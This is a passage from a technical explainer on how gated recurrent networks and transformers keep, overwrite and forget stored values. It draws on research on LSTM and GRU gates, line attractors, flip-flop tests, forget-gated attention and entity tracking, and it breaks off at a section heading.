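After 100 names, a factor of 0.999 preserves 90% of the value, while a factor of 1.01 makes it grow to 2.7 times its original size. The forget gate in the earlier LSTM example was 0.982, which would leave 16% of Ada's value. Long memory therefore requires a factor very close to 1, but the network must also be able to drop the factor to near 0 when a new name should replace Ada.

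### Deriving gates from stretched time

The LSTM's designers introduced gates to deal with conflicting demands on a single weight. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, derived much the same equations from the requirement that a network tolerate stretched time. For example, inserting nine blanks after every name in the name task makes the same content arrive more slowly. Even a few blanks between inputs can make a task impossible for a plain network to learn.

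Their derivation starts by treating the plain network as a process in continuous time:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \tanh(W_x x + W_h h + b) - h$$

Moving forward by one unit of time adds the right-hand side to $h$, which gives back the usual update, $h_{t+1} = \tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_t + b)$. Now let the input run at a fraction $\alpha$ of its former speed, for example 0.1 if each symbol takes up ten steps. The state should pass through the same values as before, but at a tenth of the speed, so the whole right-hand side has to shrink by the factor $\alpha$. If $u_t$ stands for the state that the usual update would produce, one step now gives

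$$h_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\, h_t + \alpha\, u_t$$

This is a *leaky* network, which keeps a fraction $1-\alpha$ of its old state at every step and forgets over roughly $1/\alpha$ steps. A plain network is a leaky one with $\alpha$ fixed at 1.

If the speed of the input varies, one constant is no longer enough. The network needs a changing rate $g_t$, and since nobody tells it the speed in advance, it has to compute that rate from the input and its own state. The rate lies between 0 and 1, so a sigmoid is a natural choice, and each unit can have its own:

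$$h_{t+1} = (1-g_t) \odot h_t + g_t \odot u_t$$

Here $g_t$ is an input gate and $1-g_t$ is a forget gate. During a blank, the input's own time does not advance, so $g_t$ should be close to 0 and the state should stay the same. In the name task, a name without a cue is also effectively a blank.

The derivation yields only part of an LSTM, with no output gate and with input and forget gates that always add up to 1. PBWM similarly uses one gate for both input and forgetting. The derivation also covers only stretching in time. Gates cannot compensate when the data change faster than the network takes its steps.

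To test the idea, Tallec and Ollivier trained networks with 64 units to output the previous character of a random sequence, a task that is easy unless characters are repeated. When every character was repeated the same number of times, the leaky and gated networks solved the task perfectly, while the plain network did worse once the number of repeats was moderate. When the number of repeats varied at random, only the gated network still solved the task perfectly. A constant factor is therefore enough when the timescale is constant, but the factor must depend on the input when the timescale varies.

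The derivation also suggests how to set the gates before training. For a unit to remember over about $T$ steps, its forget gate should start near $1 - 1/T$, which takes a bias (the learned offset inside the sigmoid) of $\log(T-1)$:

| Starting bias | Forget gate | Forgetting time in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 8.4 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 1,000 |

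Practitioners had usually started with a bias of 1 or 2. The *chrono initialisation* of Tallec and Ollivier instead gives each unit a random timescale, up to the longest delay $T_{max}$ that the task is likely to involve:

$$b_f \sim \log(\mathcal{U}([1, T_{max}-1])), \qquad b_i = -b_f$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution. In one test, LSTMs had to reproduce ten characters after a delay of up to 2,000 steps, and those with the chrono initialisation did far better than those with a bias of 1. In another, they had to add two marked numbers from a sequence of 750, and learned this seven times faster. The initialisation made almost no difference to predicting Wikipedia text character by character, where Tallec and Ollivier suspect that short dependencies dominate.

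A trained network's timescale should be adjustable in the same way. According to *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), if new data run at a constant multiple of the old speed, rescaling the gates is enough, and the other parameters can stay the same. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) studies such adjustments to trained networks.

### How gates create slow modes

In a network with many interacting units, any small change from a given state is a sum of components called *modes*. Each mode shrinks or grows from one step to the next by its own factor, called its eigenvalue, so no single factor describes how well the network remembers. A mode with an eigenvalue close to 1 is a *slow mode*, and it can carry information over many steps.

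Much of the research on slow modes uses the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Its main gate, the update gate $z_t$, decides between the old state and a new candidate $\tilde{h}_t$:

$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1-z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

A unit whose gate is at 1 copies its old value exactly, so it contributes an eigenvalue of 1. *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab, 2020) shows that in networks with random weights, as the weights leading into the update gates grow, the gates behave more like switches and more eigenvalues gather near 1. The LSTM's forget gate has the same effect. If each forget gate is either fully open or fully shut and there are no biases, half of the cells keep their contents exactly.

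A gated network can have many slow modes before training. In preliminary experiments by Can and colleagues, GRUs that started with more slow modes learned a long-memory task faster and more accurately. But the eigenvalues describe only a single step, and a gate that is open now may close at the next input. A network with random gates can hold information for a while, but it still has to learn which information to keep.

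Plain networks have a much narrower range of good starting weights than gated ones. Chen, Pennington and Schoenholz (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of RNNs*, calculated how long a random network can retain a trace of an early input while unrelated inputs keep arriving. The later inputs severely limit this time in a plain network, but in a network with one update gate, raising the gate's bias extends it without limit. In their test, a network received an image of a handwritten digit, then between 10 and 1,000 steps of random noise, and had to name the digit. The gated network learned to do this from a much wider range of starting weights than the plain one, with a tenth of the training.

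*Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems* (Jordan, Sokół and Park, 2019) shows that in a continuous-time GRU without input, the update gate controls how fast the state changes but doesn't move the *fixed points*, the states that don't change from one moment to the next. Their positions depend on the other weights. A network without gates also has recurrent weights, so training might arrange its fixed points to form a memory.

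### A running total without gates

A network that classifies reviews as positive or negative can do well by keeping a running total that goes up at "amazing", goes down at "horrible" and stays the same at "the". To hold this total, it needs a line of states where it can stay, one for each value. The line is a *line attractor* if the network's state returns to it when pushed off but doesn't drift along it.

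In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) looked for line attractors in LSTMs, GRUs, networks with a single update gate, and plain recurrent networks. They trained each kind of network on three review datasets (Yelp, IMDB and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) and analysed the best-performing networks.

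They first searched for approximate fixed points, which are states that hardly change when the input is zero. They found about 500 for each architecture, and these lay along a curve. The curve ran in the direction that the output layer uses to make its prediction, so moving the state along it changes the prediction from negative to positive.

They then examined small changes around each of these points. If a word $x$ arrives $k$ steps before the end of the review, its effect on the final state is approximately

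$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k \; r_a \left(\ell_a^\top J^{inp} x\right)$$

The term $J^{inp} x$ is the immediate change that the word makes to the state. The vector $\ell_a$ measures how much of this change goes into mode $a$, the eigenvalue $\lambda_a$ determines how much of that part remains after each step, and $r_a$ is the direction in which the mode moves the state.

In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest mode took about 1,000 tokens to decay to 37% of its initial size. The next two took about 100, and the rest decayed faster. An average review has about 175 words. Over that length, a change along the slowest mode keeps 84% of its size and a change along either of the next two keeps only 17%, so essentially one number lasts from the first sentence to the last. The slowest mode moves the state along the line of fixed points. Positive and negative words push the state in opposite directions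 along this line, and neutral words have almost no effect. If "delicious" adds 0.5 and "horrible" subtracts 0.8, "the soup was delicious but the service was horrible" ends at about −0.3, which is negative overall.

The plain networks had mostly learned the same mechanism, so training can produce retention without a gate. The learned mechanism resembles the carousel of the 1997 LSTM more than a forget gate, because the factor stays near 1 whatever the input. Neutral words have little effect because they barely move the network's state along the line. This works as long as a word matters equally wherever it appears, but in the name task, Ben matters only when he comes with a cue. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) found that a GRU trained on a toy version of the sentiment task handled some context by combining a line attractor with faster modes,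 which kept track of modifiers such as "not" and "extremely" for the few words they affected.

Sentiment classification is an easy test of memory. On Yelp, a classifier that only counts words, ignoring their order, was 93.4% accurate, compared with 93.0% for the plain network, 95.1% for the LSTM and 95.8% for the GRU. The plain network scored below the word-counting classifier on all three datasets. The plain network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe as another solution. They analysed only the best networks, so we can't tell from their study how often training finds a line attractor.

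The shape formed by the resting places depends on the task. With more than two categories, the network has to keep more than one total. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the resting places for $N$ categories form a shape with $N-1$ dimensions, such as a triangle for three. Networks can also hold a memory in a state that keeps changing. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) analysed more than 35,000 trained networks and found that some kept information in slowly changing states and others in limit cycles, where the state moves round a closed loop. Which mechanism prevailed depended on the learning rate, the length of the delay, and details of the task such as an added period after the response.

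### Capacity and trainability

If plain networks can form line attractors, something other than a lack of memory capacity must explain why they usually perform worse than LSTMs. In *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) measured how much different architectures can store. To keep poor training from distorting the comparison, they tuned each network's training settings automatically, often with thousands of complete training runs.

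One test measured how much a network can learn about its task by having it memorise random labels for random inputs. Every architecture stored about five bits per parameter. On average, plain networks stored slightly more than GRUs, and GRUs slightly more than LSTMs. Another test measured how much of an input a network can remember. With or without gates, all the architectures could store about one number per unit, so reproducing a random list of 64 numbers took at least 64 units. Networks with the same number of parameters also predicted Wikipedia text almost equally well.

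The differences appeared on two tasks that are hard to learn, keeping count of several independent streams of parentheses and adding numbers written as strings of characters. One-layer plain networks eventually learned both, but needed far more tuning than the gated ones. After more than 2,400 training runs on the addition task, the plain network's best result was still improving. With more layers, only gated networks solved the tasks. When Collins and colleagues instead chose the settings for the parentheses task at random, training diverged in 21.5% of runs for one-layer plain networks and 12.0% for one-layer LSTMs. With eight layers, the figures were 18.7% and 4.0%.

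Collins and colleagues conclude that gated networks do better almost entirely because they are easier to train. The evidence is strong on how much information a network can store but weaker on how long it can store it, because the memorisation test typically ran for only five steps. The parentheses and addition tasks are better evidence on duration, because they required a plain network to maintain a count or a sum, and it eventually learned to.

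### The gates have to learn too

Gates make training easier only once they have useful values, which the network must also learn. Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026), in *The RNN Homunculus*, argue that the standard explanation of gated networks overlooks this. The title recalls the homunculus that O'Reilly and Frank wanted to remove from theories of the prefrontal cortex. Gates are supposed to protect the error signal on its way back through time, but the gates themselves have to learn from that signal. In a GRU, the signal that reaches the update gate at step $t$ is

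$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = \delta_t \odot (h_{t-1} - \tilde{h}_t)$$

where $L$ is the error at the end of the sequence and $\delta_t$ is what remains of the error signal at step $t$. If the later gates don't yet preserve the state, $\delta_t$ is tiny for early steps, and the early gates learn almost nothing.

The experiments used sequences with two informative tokens among random filler. Both tokens came from the group {0, 1} or both from the group {2, 3}, and the network had to report which group it was and whether the two tokens were equal. In the hard examples, one informative token was at the start of the sequence and the other at the end. A network that has not retained the first token can still identify the group from the last one and guess whether the two are equal, which gives an accuracy of 50%.

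When Fan and colleagues trained only on hard examples, all the networks learned short sequences. As the sequences got longer, the plain network failed first, but the GRU and the LSTM also fell to about 50% accuracy. The researchers then replaced 20% of the training examples with easy ones, in which both informative tokens were among the last ten. After this change, the GRU and the LSTM averaged about 90% or more on hard test examples at every length. The plain network stayed near 50% on long sequences, even with 24 units instead of 10.

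In a simpler version with only tokens 0 and 1, they followed the gates of a GRU during training on sequences of 100 tokens. When the training data included easy examples, the update gate learned to keep more of the old state at filler tokens than at informative ones, so filler changed the state little. In the plain network, filler continued to change the state considerably. The GRU's accuracy on hard examples jumped from chance to 100% after about 55 epochs. Before the jump, the error signal at the start of the sequence had peaked at between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$, compared with about $10^{-12}$ in a run without easy examples.

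Part of what the gates learn applies to other tokens. When only the group {2, 3} had easy examples, accuracy on hard examples from the other group also rose, to between 70% and 85% on longer sequences. Both groups had the same filler, so the network could reuse what it had learned about ignoring it, but it still had to learn which tokens of the other group to store. Easy examples helped less when the informative tokens were too close to the end, because the network then got little practice in ignoring filler.

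The earlier *Understanding and Controlling Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) reported the same difficulty. A network had to remember an image and report its category when a trigger appeared. When trained on the full task from the start, it learned only to answer "null" every time. It succeeded when training began with short delays, or with only two categories, and gradually became harder.

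But the LSTM of 1997 had handled delays of 100 steps without easy examples. One reason may be that it had no forget gate, so from the start of training its cells multiplied their contents by exactly 1 at each step. Fan and colleagues started their gate biases near zero, which sets a forget gate to about 0.5 and gives it a memory of about two steps. Chrono initialisation might have let their gated networks learn the task even without easy examples. The architecture also seems to matter. Mamba and xLSTM, two newer recurrent designs, averaged above 80% on the simpler version after training on hard examples alone, and Fan and colleagues don't know why.

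### What a network can represent and what training finds

It is easy to write down a plain network that solves the hard examples in the simpler version. One unit can remember the first token:

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + 3x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is 1 for token 1, −1 for token 0, and 0 for filler. After a 1 the state settles at 0.96, and after a 0 at −0.96, and it stays there however much filler follows. Two more units can compare it with the last token. Three units are therefore enough, and no gate is necessary.

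However, gradient descent gets almost no signal to guide it toward this solution. When the state is 0.96, the slope of tanh is only 0.083, so each step back in time multiplies the error by 2 × 0.083, or about 0.17. After ten steps, less than a ten-millionth of it is left. The state returns to 0.96 after small disturbances, which makes the memory stable but also means that a small change at the first token has almost no effect on the final answer. Tallec and Ollivier describe this as a general dilemma in which stability makes gradients vanish. A gated cell avoids it by multiplying its stored value by a factor near 1, which preserves both the value going forward and the error going back.

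More data can only partly make up for a weak signal. Livi (2025), in *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, estimates how many training sequences a network needs before it can detect a dependency that spans $\ell$ steps:

$$N(\ell) \approx f(\ell)^{-\kappa}$$

where $f(\ell)$ is the strength of the learning signal over that distance and $\kappa$ depends on the noise. With ordinary noise $\kappa$ is 2, so a signal one tenth as strong requires 100 times as many sequences. With noise that often takes extreme values, $\kappa$ might be 3, and the network would need 1,000 times as many. If the signal shrinks exponentially with distance, the longest dependency that a network can learn grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. An architecture in which the signal fades more slowly is therefore worth more than a larger dataset.

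Better starting weights also help plain networks. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, a plain network read each handwritten digit in 196 pieces. When its starting weights were chosen so that signals neither grew nor shrank, it reached 90% accuracy after 750 training steps, compared with more than 16,000 with a common initialisation. Fan and colleagues gave their plain networks ordinary random weights and the same learning rate as the gated ones, so the plain networks might have done better with more careful training.

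Two differences between the tasks help explain why plain networks learned to keep a running total of sentiment but could not remember one token, even with easy examples. First, reviews contain their own easy examples, since some of the words that reveal the verdict are usually close to the end, and the weights the network learns from those words also apply to earlier ones. Second, a review often contains many such words, so the network can lose or distort a few without changing its answer. In Fan and colleagues' task, the answer depends on a single token at the far end of the sequence. A plain network gains little from retaining that token imperfectly, and the gradient is too weak to improve its retention.

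## Replacing an old value: how transformers overwrite and forget

An LSTM can replace Ada with Ben in a single step, by closing its forget gate and opening its input gate. A standard transformer has no such operation, because its context window and its residual stream only accumulate. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. If $\mathcal{F}_j$ is the output of block $j$, the vector after $i$ blocks is

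$$H_{i+1} = H_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} \mathcal{F}_j$$

Whatever one block writes therefore stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it.

Transformers learn two substitutes for erasing an old value. A later block can cancel an earlier write to the residual stream by adding its negative. An attention head can also attend to the latest valid entry in the context without reading older ones, as the Brown group's network did when Carla replaced Ben in Reg1.

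### Adding the negative

The first substitute, cancelling an old value by adding its opposite, occurs on the largest scale in massive activations, the extremely large numbers that usually appear at the first token. Sun and colleagues traced them through several models. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, block 4 writes the large numbers into a few channels of the residual stream. Later blocks add hundreds of times less to those channels, so the numbers barely change until block 62 adds numbers of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, block 14 of 72 writes them, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them.

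Feed-forward blocks do most of this work. In the affected channels, the output of such a block is roughly

$$\lambda \, (s \cdot \tilde{h})^2$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the token's normalised vector, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda$ is a very large number. A token whose vector points along $s$ gets an enormous output, and other tokens get almost none. The first token nearly always lines up with $s$, because it can attend only to itself and so goes through the same linear transformation in every text. In the models that Sun and colleagues checked, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

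This cancellation is much easier than what a forget gate does. The large numbers hardly vary from text to text, so a late block can learn to subtract a nearly fixed amount, whereas a forget gate has to clear whatever the cell holds. The models also don't need this cycle. When Sun and colleagues normalised the output of every block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8.

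A head comes closer to a forget gate if it reads what is in the stream and writes back a negative copy. Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that transformers do this as "memory management", because far more components write to the residual stream than it has dimensions. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers. They measured how much of a head's output $b$ is still present in the residual stream $a$:

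$$PR(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

For one head in layer 0, the ratio was about 1 after the head wrote its output and stayed there through layer 1. The attention heads in layer 2 reduced it to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the layer-0 head's output. When Janiak and colleagues removed that output from the input to those heads' values, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the later heads reading the earlier output.

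If the stream contains $c$ and the later heads add $-0.88c$, the result is $0.12c$, the same as multiplying $c$ by a forget gate of 0.12. A head that copies $c$ and reverses its sign matches its target automatically, whereas the subLSTM's subtracting gates needed a separate calculation to match theirs.

The example is still far from replacing one name with another. It involves one head in one small model, and what that head writes may depend little on the text. In four test prompts, Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, and its apparent contribution to the prediction stayed the same. They measured that contribution with direct logit attribution, a common method that multiplies a component's output by the model's output weights and so doesn't account for any later cancellation. The subtraction also clears space for further computation at a token without removing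 the token from memory. It affects only later layers, so a layer-1 head at any later token can still read what the first head wrote.

Larger models have single neurons that detect a direction in the residual stream and write against it. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that over 80% of the neurons that respond to a particular token push the residual stream away from that token. This makes sense because the model has to predict the next word and no longer needs the current one. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found the highest density of suppression neurons in the final layers of every model it studied, and suggests that they may delete features that earlier layers built. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) also places most neurons that write against what they detect in the last few layers, but found that one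 of them strengthened the direction it detected in some contexts.

### The flip-flop test

When Ben replaces Ada in a transformer's context, the model relies on the other substitute, which is attending to the latest entry. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) reduced this to a one-bit memory. A sequence consists of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. The instruction "w" writes the bit to memory, "i" means the bit should be ignored, and "r" must be followed by the last bit written. After "w 0 i 1 w 1 i 0 r", the answer is 1.

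Each sequence had 256 instructions. In training, 80% of them were "i" and about one in ten was a write. Two test sets used different proportions. The sparse set had 98% "i", so writes were about 100 instructions apart. The dense set had only 10% "i", so nearly every second instruction was a write.

Transformers with up to tens of millions of parameters could appear perfect on new sequences like those in training, but they made scattered errors on both test sets. Their error rate varied between random starts and even during a single training run. A single-layer LSTM with a twentieth as much training made no errors in any of 100 runs.

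Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to look for ways to reduce these errors. Bigger networks and longer training helped somewhat. Penalties that made attention more concentrated reduced the errors about tenfold, but some networks then concentrated their attention on the wrong write. Adding sparse and dense sequences to the training data worked best by far, and 6 of 25 networks trained this way made no errors that the tests could detect. Gradient descent can therefore find a dependable substitute for the forget gate in a transformer, but it needs examples of the unusual gaps, whereas the LSTM extrapolated to them from ordinary ones.

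### Relevant first, then most recent

Liu and colleagues point to softmax as one reason such a simple rule is hard to learn. If the right token scores 6 points more than every other token, it gets 98% of the attention when there are ten other tokens but only 29% when there are a thousand. Sharper attention would help with this, but not with deciding which of several writes is the latest.

*TRA* (Opper, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) traces the difficulty to the way attention combines content and position. The head has to discard the ignored bits and then pick the most recent of the rest. But a standard attention score adds a term for content to a term for distance, and these can work against each other.

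Suppose an ignored bit loses 20 points and every bit loses 1 point per instruction of distance. A write 10 instructions back scores −10, which beats an ignored bit 1 instruction back, at −21. A write 100 instructions back scores −100, which is lower than the ignored bit's score. Reducing the distance penalty to 0.1 solves this for sparse sequences, since the distant write now scores −10 against −20.1. However, the larger penalty suits dense sequences better, because with the smaller one two writes in a row differ by only 0.1 points, and the latest gets 52.5% of their joint attention instead of 73%.

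Opper and colleagues tested several kinds of attention in four-layer transformers. The table gives the share of sequences with no errors, averaged over four random starts.

| Attention | Training kind | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary position encoding | 100% | 100% | 72.8% |
| No position encoding | 100% | 0.15% | 99.97% |
| Forget gate | 100% | 100% | 93.4% |
| Threshold Relative Attention | 100% | 100% | 100% |

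Rotary encoding, the standard way language models encode position, makes the attention score depend on distance in a fixed way. Without position encoding, the network was almost perfect on sparse sequences but failed on dense ones, where it had to choose between many writes.

Threshold Relative Attention, proposed by Opper and colleagues, separates the two decisions. It first drops every token whose content score is zero or below. It then counts distance only across the remaining tokens, so a hundred ignored bits add nothing to the distance of a write. Tallec and Ollivier's gated network treated blanks similarly, by not advancing time during them.

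### A forget gate for attention

The forget gate in the table comes from Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*. Each head computes a gate from the current vector at every token, and the gates multiply the attention that later tokens pay to earlier ones:

$$f_t = \sigma(w_f \cdot x_t + b_f), \qquad A_{ij} \propto \left( \prod_{l=j+1}^{i} f_l \right) e^{q_i \cdot k_j}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$. If the gate is 0.01 when Ben arrives with a cue, Ada's share of the attention shrinks a hundredfold relative to Ben's, for this query and all later ones. When both match the query equally well, Ben gets 99% of the attention the two receive.

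This forgetting is less permanent than in an LSTM, because Ada's key and value are still in memory and a strong enough match can outweigh the gate. Because of softmax, the gate weakens old tokens only relative to newer ones. If nothing after the gate attracts any attention, the old tokens recover their full share.

Lin and colleagues trained models with 760 million parameters on about 48 billion tokens, in texts of 16,384 tokens. The models with forget gates predicted text better than ordinary transformers, within that length and beyond it, and needed no position encoding. Some heads learned gates that limited attention to nearby words, while others could still attend to the whole text. Gates that depended on the input also worked better than a fixed decay rate for each head.

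Linear attention uses the same gate to erase for real. It replaces the growing list of keys and values with a matrix of fixed size, $S$, which a forget gate can shrink before each new write:

$$S_t = f_t \, S_{t-1} + v_t \, \phi(k_t)^\top$$

The vector $v_t$ is the new value, and $\phi(k_t)$ is a transformed key that serves as its address. The model cannot recover what $f_t$ removes. Lin and colleagues tested recurrent models, including Mamba-2, which has a gate of this kind. These models stopped benefiting from additional context after roughly 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. They also did badly at finding a single fact in a long text, which the Forgetting Transformer did almost perfectly within its training length. Keeping everything and choosing later works better when it is unclear in advance which detail will matter.

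Building a gate into the architecture doesn't guarantee perfect performance on the flip-flop task either. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) reports that Mamba-2 reached 100% accuracy on sequences like those in its training data, but on a different kind of sequence it reached 96.25% with one layer and 99.05% with two. The models also failed to generalise on a version with an instruction to undo an earlier write, which requires the old value that a simple overwrite destroys.

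### Erasing by address

When a head has a single forget gate for several registers, closing it to forget the value Ben in Reg1 also weakens the value Ada in Reg0. Another head with its own gate could preserve Ada, but PBWM avoids the problem by gating each stripe separately.

The method in *PaTH Attention* (2025) can erase one address at a time. Every new token $t$ changes the keys of all earlier tokens:

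$$k_j \leftarrow (I - \beta_t \, w_t w_t^\top) \, k_j$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, the direction $w_t$ has length 1, and the strength $\beta_t$ lies between 0 and 2. The network computes both from the input. With $\beta_t = 1$, the operation removes the part of each key that lies along $w_t$. Suppose that Ada's key is (1, 0), for Reg0, and Ben's is (0, 1), for Reg1. When Carla enters Reg1 with $w_t = (0, 1)$, Ben's key becomes (0, 0) and Ada's stays (1, 0). A query for Reg1 no longer matches Ben. DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, applies the same operation to its matrix $S$, and Gated DeltaNet adds a forget gate.

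PaTH nearly eliminated flip-flop errors in very small models with one layer and two heads. On sparse sequences, the error rate was 40.3% with rotary encoding, 36.3% with a forget gate and 0.0001% with PaTH. The comparison may slightly understate what a forget gate can do, since it did much better in the four-layer models of Opper and colleagues. A single-layer model has no earlier layer to link a bit with the instruction before it, but PaTH has that link built in because it computes $w_t$ with a short filter across three tokens.

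Address-specific erasing and a general forget gate work well together. The next table compares 760-million-parameter language models trained on texts of 4,096 tokens. RULER is a collection of tests on long texts, and in PhoneBook the model must look up one entry in a long list.

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | RULER, 16,000 tokens | PhoneBook, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding | 19.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
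| Forget gate | 18.33 | 4.9 | 17.7 |
| PaTH | 18.03 | 18.7 | 0.0 |
| PaTH and forget gate | 17.35 | 22.6 | 66.6 |

These gains suggest that ordinary attention can be improved for real language as well as for flip-flops. How much of the gains comes from better overwriting is unclear, because both additions also replace or extend how the model encodes position.

### Tracking a changing world

The changes described in text are more varied than a flip-flop's. For example, an object can enter a box, leave it or move to another. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and then asked what was in one of the boxes.

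An LSTM-like memory would update its record after each instruction. To look for such a record, Tang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of CodeLlama-13B at the last token of the question. Classifiers that predicted whether an object was in the queried box were nearly 90% accurate, compared with about 50% by chance. Classifiers that predicted where each mentioned object was stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% by chance. The vectors at the ends of the instructions didn't contain an updated record either. The model apparently leaves the changes as they are in the text and combines the relevant ones when it gets the question.

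Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion about swaps in two Gemma and two Llama models. If Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the text then swaps their contents, the models keep the original bindings. When asked about Box R, they replace R's binding ID with Box S's and use it to retrieve "sock" from the original sentence. In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads alone answered 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of heads.

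One group of these heads selects the address. Oh and Demberg copied the group's attention pattern from a prompt that listed the two boxes in reverse order and had different objects. The score of "rabbit", the object now at the selected position, rose by 6.79. When only the objects differed between the prompts, copying the pattern raised the score of the other prompt's object by 0.26. The heads therefore pass on the object's position rather than its identity.

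This gives the right answer without overwriting anything. The model also has to handle removal, and Tang and colleagues found that it does so crudely. The instruction "Remove the jar from Box 2" leaves a mark on the word "jar", and when the model answers the question, it scores marked objects lower than it otherwise would. The mark that affects the answer is tied to the object and not to the box, so the model in effect removes the jar from every box. The original test could not reveal this because each object was in only one box. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of examples in which this mechanism should cause errors, and measured how often the model wrongly left out the object.

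| Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes a hat from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Both boxes contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

When the researchers deleted the mark from the smaller model's vectors, the missing object came back in 66% of the first kind of failure and 73% of the second, but only 24% of the third, where the model also has to get the order of the two instructions right. A gate that clears one stripe could not cause such confusion between boxes. The larger model's 1% shows that a transformer can learn the order, although it still made many errors when two boxes involved the same object.

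Transformers can also combine changes step by step when a task requires it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained language models to follow sequences of permutations, in which each reordering acts on the result of the one before, so looking up the latest entry is not enough. The models learned to combine neighbouring reorderings into longer ones over successive layers, and some first computed parity, a simpler property of the sequence. Tang and colleagues suspect that this is less necessary with boxes because the instructions name the objects.

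### When old values pile up

Transformers have more trouble using the latest value as old ones accumulate. In the experiments of *Unable to Forget*, most wrong answers were values that had since been replaced. Telling the models to forget earlier values, or labelling those values as outdated, hardly helped. *Unable to Forget* contrasts this with people, whose accuracy drops somewhat at first but then levels off, apparently because they detach outdated values before storing new ones.

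Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested 39 models on sequences that repeatedly changed the values of 46 categories, then asked for either the first value or the latest. With three values per category, the models got about 94% right on both questions. With 300 values per category, they got 25% of the first values right but only 3% of the latest. More than half of the wrong answers about the latest value were earlier values from the same category.

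A forget gate would produce the opposite pattern, since overwriting makes the first value unavailable and the latest one easy to retrieve. Architecture can't be the whole explanation, though. Chattaraj and Raj combined accuracy across all numbers of updates into a score with a maximum of about 188. OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest ones, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170. *Unable to Forget* found that larger models coped better with old values, but model size made little difference to the latest-value scores in Chattaraj and Raj's tests, perhaps because more of the models they tested use only part of their parameters for each token. The tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, but Claude Opus 4.5's score shows that a language model can usually retrieve the latest value despite hundreds of outdated ones.

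## Retrieving by similarity: gated networks that learn attention, and heads that match memory models

Transformers can learn substitutes for an LSTM's gates, and some recurrent networks with built-in gates learn to compute attention. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) proves that gated recurrent networks can compute attention and shows that some trained ones do. The proof alone would not establish the second result, because training may not find a solution that the architecture allows. Attention also has nearly the same form as several models of human and animal memory. Whether the brain uses attention is a separate question, and a trained network could learn this computation even if the brain does not use it.

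### Attention as a recurrent network

If a head does without softmax, its output at step $t$ is the sum of the values so far, each multiplied by the match between its key and the current query:

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} v_j \,(k_j^\top q_t) = \Big(\sum_{j \le t} v_j k_j^\top\Big)\, q_t$$

In the second form, the query is outside the sum, and the bracketed sum is the matrix $S$ that linear attention carries from step to step, here without a forget gate. The layer is therefore a recurrent network whose state is $S$. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, derived a version that transforms the queries and keys so that every match is positive, and divides by a second running sum so that the weights add up to 1. Softmax attention fits the same scheme in theory, but the transformed keys would need infinitely many dimensions, so a recurrent network of finite size can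 match linear attention exactly but not the softmax attention used in most language models.

The difference matters when keys overlap. Suppose Ada's key is (1, 0) and Ben's is (0, 1). The query (1, 0) then returns Ada's value exactly. If Ben's key is (0.6, 0.8) instead, the same query returns Ada's value plus 0.6 times Ben's. Softmax could make Ben's share as small as needed by scaling up the scores.

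### Building attention out of gates

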